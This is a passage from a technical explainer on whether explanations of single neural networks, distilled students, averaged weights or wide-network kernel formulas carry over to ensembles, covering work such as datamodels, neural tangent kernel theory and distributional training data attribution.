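Starting the student near the teacher's weights doesn't work when the teacher is an ensemble. An ensemble of five networks has five sets of weights, and a student large enough to start near all of them would be the ensemble written as one wide network.

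### Same outputs, different steps

Suppose a student matched the ensemble almost perfectly. Whether its explanation would then apply to the ensemble depends on the kind of explanation.

Shapley values carry over well from the student to the ensemble, because they depend only on outputs. Each Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two outputs. If the student's output is within ε of the ensemble's on every input that the method evaluates, each difference changes by at most 2ε, and so does each feature's Shapley value. Those inputs include artificial ones that the method creates by replacing some features, so an analyst has to check agreement on them as well as on ordinary test data.

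A student network can closely match the ensemble's outputs and still have very different gradients. For example, if the student computes the ensemble's function plus 0.01 · sin(1000x), the outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but the slopes can differ by 10.

An explanation of the student's mechanism is even less likely to hold for the ensemble. The average of the three networks that add modulo 7 gives the right answer a score of 1 and every wrong answer −1/6. A student could reproduce these scores exactly by storing them in a table for the 49 possible questions. It would then be looking answers up, while the ensemble's members all rotate points around a circle.

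In the ResNet-20 experiment, Stanton and colleagues measured internal similarity separately from agreement in outputs. For internal similarity, they used centred kernel alignment, a score that equals 1 when two networks arrange a set of inputs in the same way. Students that began from the teacher's own starting weights were slightly more similar to it internally than students with random starts (0.951 against 0.939 in the first of three stages), but they agreed with its outputs no more often (77% in both cases). Internal similarity and matching outputs are therefore separate properties, and an analyst who wants to transfer a mechanism has to test for it directly. For example, they can cover the headlights in many photographs and compare how far the student's and the ensemble's scores fall. If the scores fall equally, both depend on headlights to the same degree, although they may process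 them differently.

### Averaging the weights

Another way to turn several networks into one is to average their weights. This fails for independent runs, whose hidden units are in different orders, but it can work for networks that are close together in weight space.

A network with one hidden unit shows why. With a weight of w in and v out, it computes w·v·x for positive x. For two such networks,

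average of the outputs − output of the averaged weights = (w₁ − w₂)(v₁ − v₂)/4 · x

If one network multiplies its input x by weights of 1 and 1, and another by 1.1 and 1.1, they compute x and 1.21x. The average of their outputs is 1.105x, and a network with their averaged weights computes 1.1025x, which is almost the same. The error is proportional to the product of the two weight differences, so it is a hundred times smaller if the networks' weights are ten times closer together. In larger networks, the error also shrinks with the square of the distance between the weights, as long as the output changes smoothly with the weights.

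Averaging is useful because the members' outputs differ, and these differences shrink only in proportion to the distance between their weights. Members can therefore differ enough to be worth averaging while being close enough that averaging their weights approximates averaging their outputs. Networks fine-tuned briefly from one pretrained model are natural candidates because they start with the same units in the same order.

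Starting two full training runs from the same random weights isn't enough to make the networks end in the same region. Jordan found that changing a single starting weight by a tenth of a percent left two networks disagreeing almost as often as two unrelated ones. In Stanton and colleagues' ResNet-20 experiment, a student that started 37.5% of the way from random weights to the teacher's weights ended in the teacher's region, but one that started 25% of the way didn't. This is indirect evidence of how close the student must start, because they didn't average any weights, and it comes from one design and one dataset.

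When weight averaging works, it suits mechanistic analysis better than distillation does. The averaged network keeps the members' units, so an analyst who has studied unit 17 in one member can check whether unit 17 has the same function in the averaged network. The units of a student trained from new random weights have no such correspondence with the members' units.

### One larger network instead

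A company could also train one larger network instead of an ensemble. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a single ResNet-28-10, which is five times as wide as ResNet-28-2, scored 81.51% on CIFAR-100, slightly more than an ensemble of ten of the narrower networks.

Ensembles are supposed to have advantages beyond accuracy, above all better estimates of uncertainty on unfamiliar data. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, examined this claim by splitting the ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. For a network that gives class i a probability of pᵢ, they define uncertainty as U = 1 − Σ pᵢ². Then

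uncertainty of the ensemble = average uncertainty of the members + variance between the members

The two members described at the start gave one class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. If there are only two classes, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.5, which average 0.34. The variance of their probabilities, summed over both classes, is 0.08. The averaged probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, have an uncertainty of 0.42, which is the sum of 0.34 and 0.08.

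Ensemble members disagree more on unfamiliar images, but only because each member's prediction is less certain, so their disagreement is not a separate sign that the data is unfamiliar. Abe and colleagues compared ensembles on ordinary and shifted test sets, for ten designs trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. When the members' average uncertainty was the same, the variance between their predictions was nearly the same on both kinds of data.

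A single larger network improved on many of the same images as an ensemble. For each CIFAR-10 test image, Abe and colleagues measured how much the error changed when they replaced a single ResNet-18 with an ensemble of ResNet-18s, and when they replaced it with one wider network of similar accuracy. The correlation between the two changes was 0.81, and it was 0.62 with a different small network, VGG-11. For both ensembles and single networks, the same rule roughly predicted performance on shifted data from ordinary test scores.

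This weakens the case for using an ensemble when someone has to explain the system. If one larger network is as accurate and as well calibrated, the company can deploy that network and explain it directly. But an explanation of the larger network may not apply to an ensemble that is still in use. With a correlation of 0.81 between their improvements, the two systems can still behave differently on many images, and the larger network was not trained on the ensemble's outputs. The explanation of the larger network also depends on its random seed.

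### Students in hospitals and genomics

Medical researchers have distilled ensembles mainly because running them takes more computing power than hospitals and registries have. *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models* proposes that cancer registries use student networks to sort pathology reports with fewer confident mistakes. A registry that does this runs only the student, so the student is the right network to explain.

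Where the student and ensemble differ can matter as much as how often. *Knowledge distillation with ensembles of convolutional neural networks for medical image segmentation* describes students distilled from ensembles that outline organs in scans. The student matched or outperformed the ensemble on two of three datasets, but the ensemble was better for some structures in heart images. They differed mostly near the borders between structures and background. An explanation of how the student recognises the middle of a heart chamber would therefore probably hold for the ensemble, but an explanation of where it draws the edge might not.

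*Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation*, by Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues, presents DEGU, a method for networks that predict how stretches of DNA regulate genes. DEGU first trains several copies of one model from different random starting weights. It then trains a single network, called the student, with one output for the average of the copies' predictions and another for how much those predictions vary. Zhou and colleagues intend the method to make predictions more robust and easier to explain.

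Explanations should vary less between students distilled from different ensembles than between single training runs. An average of ten runs changes less from seed to seed than one run does, so the students have more similar targets. But the students could all simplify their ensembles' functions in the same way, so agreement between their attributions is not evidence that those attributions describe the ensembles correctly. The direct test is to compare a student's attributions with the average of its ensemble members' attributions.

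The second output keeps information that ordinary distillation discards. For the input (1, −1) in the toy model, a student that reproduced both the average and the spread would give 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and an analyst could attribute that deviation to the features that cause it. Whether the student learns the spread again depends on the distillation data. The members all give the same output on pairs of equal inputs, so a student that saw only such pairs could learn to report a deviation of 0 everywhere. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds that existing methods have difficulty preserving an ensemble's uncertainty, partly because smaller networks tend to vary less.

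AlphaGenome, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the effects of changes in DNA, is reportedly another student distilled from many teachers. According to Clinical Laboratory International, it beat existing methods on 25 of 26 tests of predicting a variant's effects. Those tests measure accuracy, so a high score doesn't show that the model makes its predictions the same way its teachers did. Biologists who use only the released model don't need to know whether it does, but if they want to treat a stretch of DNA it highlights as a finding about the genome, they need to know whether a second student would highlight the same stretch.

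### When one run may be enough

All these replacements require extra training, which is unnecessary if the runs already agree. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) report a possible case of such agreement in *Explainability From Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction*. T cells use receptors to detect infected cells. These receptors bind to a peptide, a short protein fragment, that a molecule called MHC displays on the infected cell's surface. A receptor has two chains, alpha and beta, with three loops each. The study's models predict whether a given receptor binds a given peptide.

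Li and colleagues explain a model by following its attributions through training:

1. At regular intervals, record how important each position in the receptor and the peptide is to the prediction.
2. Group the positions whose importance rises and falls at similar times.
3. Describe each group by the role its positions play in the known three-dimensional structure, such as "peptide buried in the MHC".

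Every model was trained with three seeds, and the explanations were compared across seeds for two of the models. In all three runs, NetTCR-2.2, an image-style convolutional network, relied mainly on contacts between the peptide and the MHC, and it relied on the same three of the receptor's loops. The explanations for TULIP, a transformer, were also similar across runs, and in every run a group of positions in the third beta loop became important early in training.

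The explanations are coarse, which probably helps them agree, since broad regions of an image also gave more stable results than single pixels. Part of the agreement may come from the labels. About 75% of peptide positions lie buried in the MHC, so most groups of peptide positions would be labelled as buried whatever the network had learned. Li and colleagues compared plots of the runs by eye, without scoring their agreement, and didn't average the models' predictions. Changing the attribution method altered the explanations more visibly than changing the seed did.

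Stable explanations also don't mean that a model predicts well. On a benchmark of peptides absent from training, NetTCR-2.2 scored 0.516, where guessing gives 0.5. Its three runs may all rely on the same features, and those features may not help with new peptides.

*XAI-REFINE* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach to models that estimate a person's age from brain scans. It trains models with several random seeds and scores each candidate finding on how consistently it recurs, how broadly it could be checked and how well its size agrees between runs. The lowest of the three scores has to pass a threshold, so broad coverage can't make up for poor agreement. The finding must also pass a separate test of whether it describes the models faithfully.

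An analyst can get a first indication of whether one run is enough by comparing its attributions with those of a second run. By the estimate used for credit classifiers, a correlation of 0.9 between the two implies a correlation of about 0.95 between one run and the average of very many. A correlation of 0.3 implies only 0.55, in which case the analyst should explain the ensemble itself or deploy a single network in its place.

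## Very wide networks and explanation by training examples

For one idealised kind of network, an exact formula gives the average over all possible runs. An analyst can compute this average without training or inspecting any network, whereas distilling an ensemble, averaging its saliency maps and comparing two of its members all require trained networks. The formula gives each prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels, so it explains the average in terms of the training examples.

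### A formula for the average

For infinitely wide networks,

average prediction at x = K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · y

Here X is the list of training inputs, y is the list of their labels and x is a new input. K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one input changes the output on another. For two inputs, it is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights:

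K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

K(x, X) is a row with one entry for each training example, and K(X, X) is a table with an entry for every pair of training examples.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Every hidden layer is infinitely wide, and the network divides each layer's weighted sums by the square root of the layer's width (the standard scaling).
- The starting weights are independent draws from a normal distribution, so the untrained network's output on any input averages 0 across seeds.
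- Training minimises squared error by gradient descent in very small steps until the network fits every label.
- K(X, X) has an inverse.

According to *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), K is then the same for every random start and stays constant during training. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) shows that such a network behaves like its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights, which is a linear model. If f₀ is the function that a run computes before training, the run ends at

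f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · (y − f₀(X))

Averaging over seeds removes both f₀ terms and leaves the formula above.

### The prediction as a sum of labels

Suppose there are two training examples with labels 1 and −1. Each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other, and the new input has kernel values of 0.8 and 0.6 with them:

K(X, X) = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], K(x, X) = [0.8, 0.6]

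Multiplying K(x, X) by the inverse of K(X, X) gives weights of 0.667 and 0.267. The average prediction is therefore 0.667 · 1 + 0.267 · (−1) = 0.4.

The weights differ from the raw similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 because the two training examples resemble each other. Training on either one changes the output on the other, and the inverse corrects for this overlap. The explanation is complete in that the two contributions, 0.667 and −0.267, add up exactly to the prediction.

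The sum is much longer with a real dataset. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the explanation of one prediction has 50,000 terms, and K(X, X) has 2.5 billion entries for a single output.

### How far one run is from the average

Runs still differ at infinite width. In the example, suppose a run's untrained network outputs 0.3 on the new input, −0.3 on the first training example and 0 on the second. After training, it predicts 0.9 on the new input. A run that starts with the opposite outputs ends at −0.1, and the two average 0.4. Both predictions use the same weights on the labels, but each also includes a term that depends on the network's outputs before training.

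The toy model with two equal inputs is an extreme case. Its gradient with respect to the weights is (x1, x2), so the kernel value between (1, 1) and (1, −1) is 0. Run A's output on (1, −1) therefore comes entirely from its initial weights.

*Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks* (2019) explains that the runs' predictions follow a normal distribution throughout training. The spread of this distribution depends on the variances and covariances of the networks' outputs before training. If these equaled the kernel values above, with K(x, x) = 1, the trained predictions would have a standard deviation of 0.55, and nearly a quarter of runs would give a negative prediction even though the average is 0.4.

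Networks of finite width also differ because the kernel itself varies with the starting weights, so each run weights the training labels slightly differently. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) separates this effect from that of the starting function. The variance added by the varying kernel is proportional to 1/h, where h is the width, so making the layers four times as wide halves the typical deviation. Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed the pattern in ensembles of 100 linearised networks (networks replaced by their Taylor expansions), using small subsets of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

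Kobayashi and colleagues also tried removing the starting function by subtracting the untrained network's output throughout training. At infinite width, this would leave the ensemble's average unchanged and make every run equal to it, so explaining one run would explain the ensemble. Linearised networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images roughly fitted the prediction of an unchanged average, with ordinary ensembles scoring 36.4% and ensembles with the subtraction scoring 37.2%. But when they trained real networks of the same width on the full dataset, ordinary ensembles scored 62.7% and ensembles with the subtraction scored 57.0%. The infinite-width theory does not explain that gap, because leftover noise from the starting functions should, if anything, have hurt the ordinary ensemble.

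### Infinite ensembles and infinite width

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove a related result for a simpler class of models. A random-feature model computes

h(x) = (1/√D) · Σ θᵢ · φ(ωᵢ, x), with i running from 1 to D

As in Allen-Zhu and Li's kernel models, training adjusts only the weights θᵢ of D fixed features. Each feature is set by random numbers ωᵢ. If the model has more features than training examples, it is overparameterised, and many choices of θ fit the labels perfectly. Gradient descent starting from θ = 0 finds the one with the smallest norm.

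According to the theorem, the average of infinitely many such models, each with its own random features, equals a single model with infinitely many features. Both predict k(x, X) · k(X, X)⁻¹ · y. This formula has the same form as the earlier one, but here k(x, x′) is the average of φ(ω, x) · φ(ω, x′) over the random features, not the neural tangent kernel. With 12 training examples, an infinite ensemble of 50-feature models therefore makes the same predictions as an infinite ensemble of 5,000-feature models.

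The proof requires that the features rarely take extreme values and that they can fit any labels on the training inputs. ReLU features fail the second condition because they may all be zero on some input, but smooth functions arbitrarily close to ReLU satisfy it. The equality is exact only without a penalty on large weights. With a small penalty, the difference grows at most in proportion to the penalty. In a test with six training points, Dern and colleagues averaged 10,000 ReLU models and could see no difference between the average and the infinitely wide model.

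They also calculate how far one member is from the average. If the features are Gaussian (jointly normal across inputs) and N is the number of training examples,

variance of one member = r² · (yᵀ k(X, X)⁻¹ y) / (D − N − 1)

where r² = k(x, x) − k(x, X) · k(X, X)⁻¹ · k(X, x). With the numbers from the two-point example, r² is 0.307 and the term in brackets is 4. A member with 103 features then has a standard deviation of 0.11 around the prediction of 0.4, and one with 403 features has 0.055. These models start from zero, so they keep no remnant of a starting function, and a wide enough member is a good substitute for the whole ensemble.

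Dern and colleagues conclude that the spread among ensemble members measures how much a prediction would change if the model were wider. The spread matches a standard measure of uncertainty only under special assumptions, such as Gaussian features. Their conclusion supports Abe and colleagues' finding that ensembles and larger single networks improve on many of the same images. In experiments with real neural networks on 12,000 housing records, large ensembles also came closer to one large network as their members got larger, though less sharply than random-feature models did.

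### When the features do change

The kernel formula's main limitation is that it describes networks whose internal features barely change during training. K depends on the network's design and on the inputs, but not on the labels. Suppose one task is to label a set of photographs "car" or "cat", and another is to label the same photographs "day" or "night". The formula gives every pair of photographs the same similarity in both tasks, so each training photograph's label also has the same weight in both. A network that learns features could come to treat two photographs as similar in the first task because both show wheels, or in the second because both have a dark sky.

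Learning features often makes a network more accurate. Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge that training close to the linear regime has produced less powerful models in practice. Allen-Zhu and Li's kernel ensembles also lost their entire accuracy gain in distillation because they do not learn features.

Whether the formula applies depends on output scaling and the loss as well as width. A network of ordinary width can train almost linearly if its output is scaled differently. An analyst can check for this by computing the kernel K before and after training. If K has changed substantially, the weights that the starting kernel gives to training examples may be wrong. The formula also assumes squared error, so it doesn't cover most classifiers, which minimise cross-entropy.

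### Explaining the average with 300,000 networks

Datamodels also explain average predictions by training examples, but they make no assumptions about width. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained networks on many different subsets of the data and recorded how the output on one chosen image depended on which examples were present. Their procedure for CIFAR-10 was as follows:

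1. Choose a random half of the 50,000 training images and train a small ResNet on it from a random start.
2. Record the network's margin on the chosen image, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest wrong logit.
3. Repeat this 300,000 times with new halves.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the margin from the list of images present: predicted margin = θ₀ + the sum of θⱼ over every training image j in the subset.

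The fit minimises squared error plus a penalty that sets many of the weights θⱼ to zero. Minimising squared error makes the datamodel predict an average. If two runs on the same subset with different seeds give margins of 1 and 3, the best single prediction is 2, which averages out the effect of the seed.

Each network took 17 seconds to train on one A100 graphics processor, and the whole set took about 1,400 processor-hours. A machine with eight of these processors could train the set in about a week. The same networks can be used for every test image, so explaining 10,000 images requires hardly more training than explaining one.

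To test the datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of several new subsets and averaged their margins. The correlation between predicted and actual averages was above 0.99. They then used the datamodels to predict how the average margin would change if they removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen images from the full training set. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite photographs. They say they have very little justification for why a linear model should predict the result of training so well.

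The datamodels also showed how few examples some predictions depend on. For about half of 300 random test images, removing 250 or fewer well-chosen training images was enough to make networks misclassify the image on average. For a fifth of them, fewer than 40 were enough. Retraining confirmed the estimates for more than 90% of the 300 images.

### What counts as an example's contribution

The two-point example shows how datamodels differ from the kernel formula. The formula gives an average prediction of 0.4 when the training set contains both examples, 0.8 with only the first, −0.6 with only the second and 0 with neither. A linear datamodel fitted to these four cases, with each counted equally, gives the first example a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of −0.5.

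| Measure of contribution | Example with label 1 | Example with label −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Term in the kernel formula | 0.667 | −0.267 |
| Prediction with both examples minus prediction without this one | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Datamodel weight | 0.9 | −0.5 |

All three rows correctly describe the same average, but they measure different things. The kernel terms divide up one prediction, the second row gives the effect of removing one example from the full training set, and the datamodel averages such effects over different training sets. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends separating the quantity being estimated from the method used to estimate it, which would help analysts avoid comparing numbers from different rows.

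The size of the subsets matters for similar reasons. Suppose the training set contains ten nearly identical photographs of a plane. Removing one changes almost nothing while the others remain, so the datamodel may give each little weight. Small subsets often leave out most of the ten, which makes their shared effect visible. For one test image, fitting a datamodel on 10% subsets revealed a group of near-duplicates that fitting one on 50% subsets did not.

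### Which average a datamodel describes

A datamodel predicts the average of the members' margins, which is not the margin of their averaged logits. For the three networks that add modulo 7, the average margin is 0.377 and the margin of the averaged logits is 1.167. The margin of the averaged logits is never smaller than the average margin, so an ensemble that averages logits is right whenever the average margin is positive, and it can also be right when the average margin is negative. To explain the ensemble's logits exactly, an analyst should fit a datamodel to each logit instead of the margin.

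A datamodel also describes the average over all possible runs, not the average of ten particular networks, so it would miss anything those ten shared by chance.

Datamodels are much easier to compare than hidden units, because weight 17 refers to training image 17 in every datamodel, whichever seeds or network designs produced the runs. Ilyas and colleagues point out that this lets people compare two kinds of network without first matching their internal representations. For example, two groups of analysts who studied different designs could check whether both averages depend on the same training images.

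*The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) describes TRAK, a method that needs far fewer training runs because it does not retrain on thousands of subsets. TRAK replaces each trained network with an approximation that is linear in its weights, much as the kernel theory does, and averages the resulting scores over several networks.

### Examples that affect the runs but not the average

Some training examples hardly affect the average but largely determine how much the runs disagree. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define an example's influence as the difference between two distributions of outputs, one over runs trained with the example and one over runs trained without it. They suggest several measures of that difference:

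- Mean influence is the change in the average output.
- Variance influence is the change in the variance between runs.
- Wasserstein influence is the distance between the distributions. For a single output with equally many runs in each group, it is found by sorting both sets of outputs, pairing them in order and taking the square root of the mean squared difference.

In the toy model with two equal inputs, suppose the training data also include the input (1, −1) with the label 0. Every run then learns x1 + x2 and outputs 0 on (1, −1). Without that example, run A outputs 2 and run B outputs −2. The average output is 0 with or without the example, so the example's mean influence on this output is 0, but its Wasserstein influence is 2. An analyst who looked only at the average would call the example irrelevant, but one run can represent the ensemble only when the example is in the training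 data.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression task. Removing the training example with the largest Wasserstein influence changed the average only modestly but made the runs disagree much more. A different example had the largest mean influence. For a network trained on MNIST, they predicted that removing certain examples would reduce the variance between runs with little effect on the mean, and retraining confirmed this.

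Retraining without every candidate example would be too expensive, so they estimate the effect from runs trained on the full data:

1. Train several runs on all the examples.
2. For each run, estimate how its final weights would have changed without the example.
3. Shift the weights by that amount and recompute the output.
4. Compare the outputs before and after the shift, over all the runs.

One way to do the second step is unrolled differentiation, which follows the example's effect through every weight update. An influence function takes less computation and needs only the final weights. It estimates the shift as H⁻¹∇ℓ/N, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the example, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss and N is the number of examples. The usual derivation assumes that training has a single best solution, which is false for neural networks. Mlodozeniec and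 colleagues prove that unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function under weaker conditions, except for a component of the shift along directions in which the loss is flat. On a concrete-strength dataset, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 90% late in training.

Influence functions have a mixed record. Ilyas and colleagues found that they often failed to pick out training images similar to a given test image. Other researchers had reported that influence functions couldn't predict the result of retraining without one example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that such retraining mostly measures noise, because removing one example barely changes the distribution of results, while the seed changes each run considerably. This is a reasonable defence. If removing an example shifts the average by a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs,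 measuring that shift with a standard error half its size takes about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. But this also means that nobody can check the estimate for a single example without a very large number of runs, so the evidence is better for groups of examples.

### What a list of examples leaves out

Explanations by training examples describe how training data lead to a prediction, but not how a network computes it. Suppose a datamodel shows that an ensemble labels a photograph "car" because of 40 training images. If all 40 show red cars from the front on wet roads, the analyst can't tell from the list whether the ensemble's members respond to the headlights, the colour or the road. To find out, the analyst would have to edit the photograph and see how the ensemble's output changes. The datamodel can't predict the result because it describes only the original photograph,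 and the edited one would need its own datamodel.

Like a mean saliency map, the list cannot show whether every member uses several cues or different members use different cues. In the networks that add modulo 113, a datamodel for one sum might list the training sums that help most, but it would not contain the rotations or frequencies that each network uses to compute the answer.
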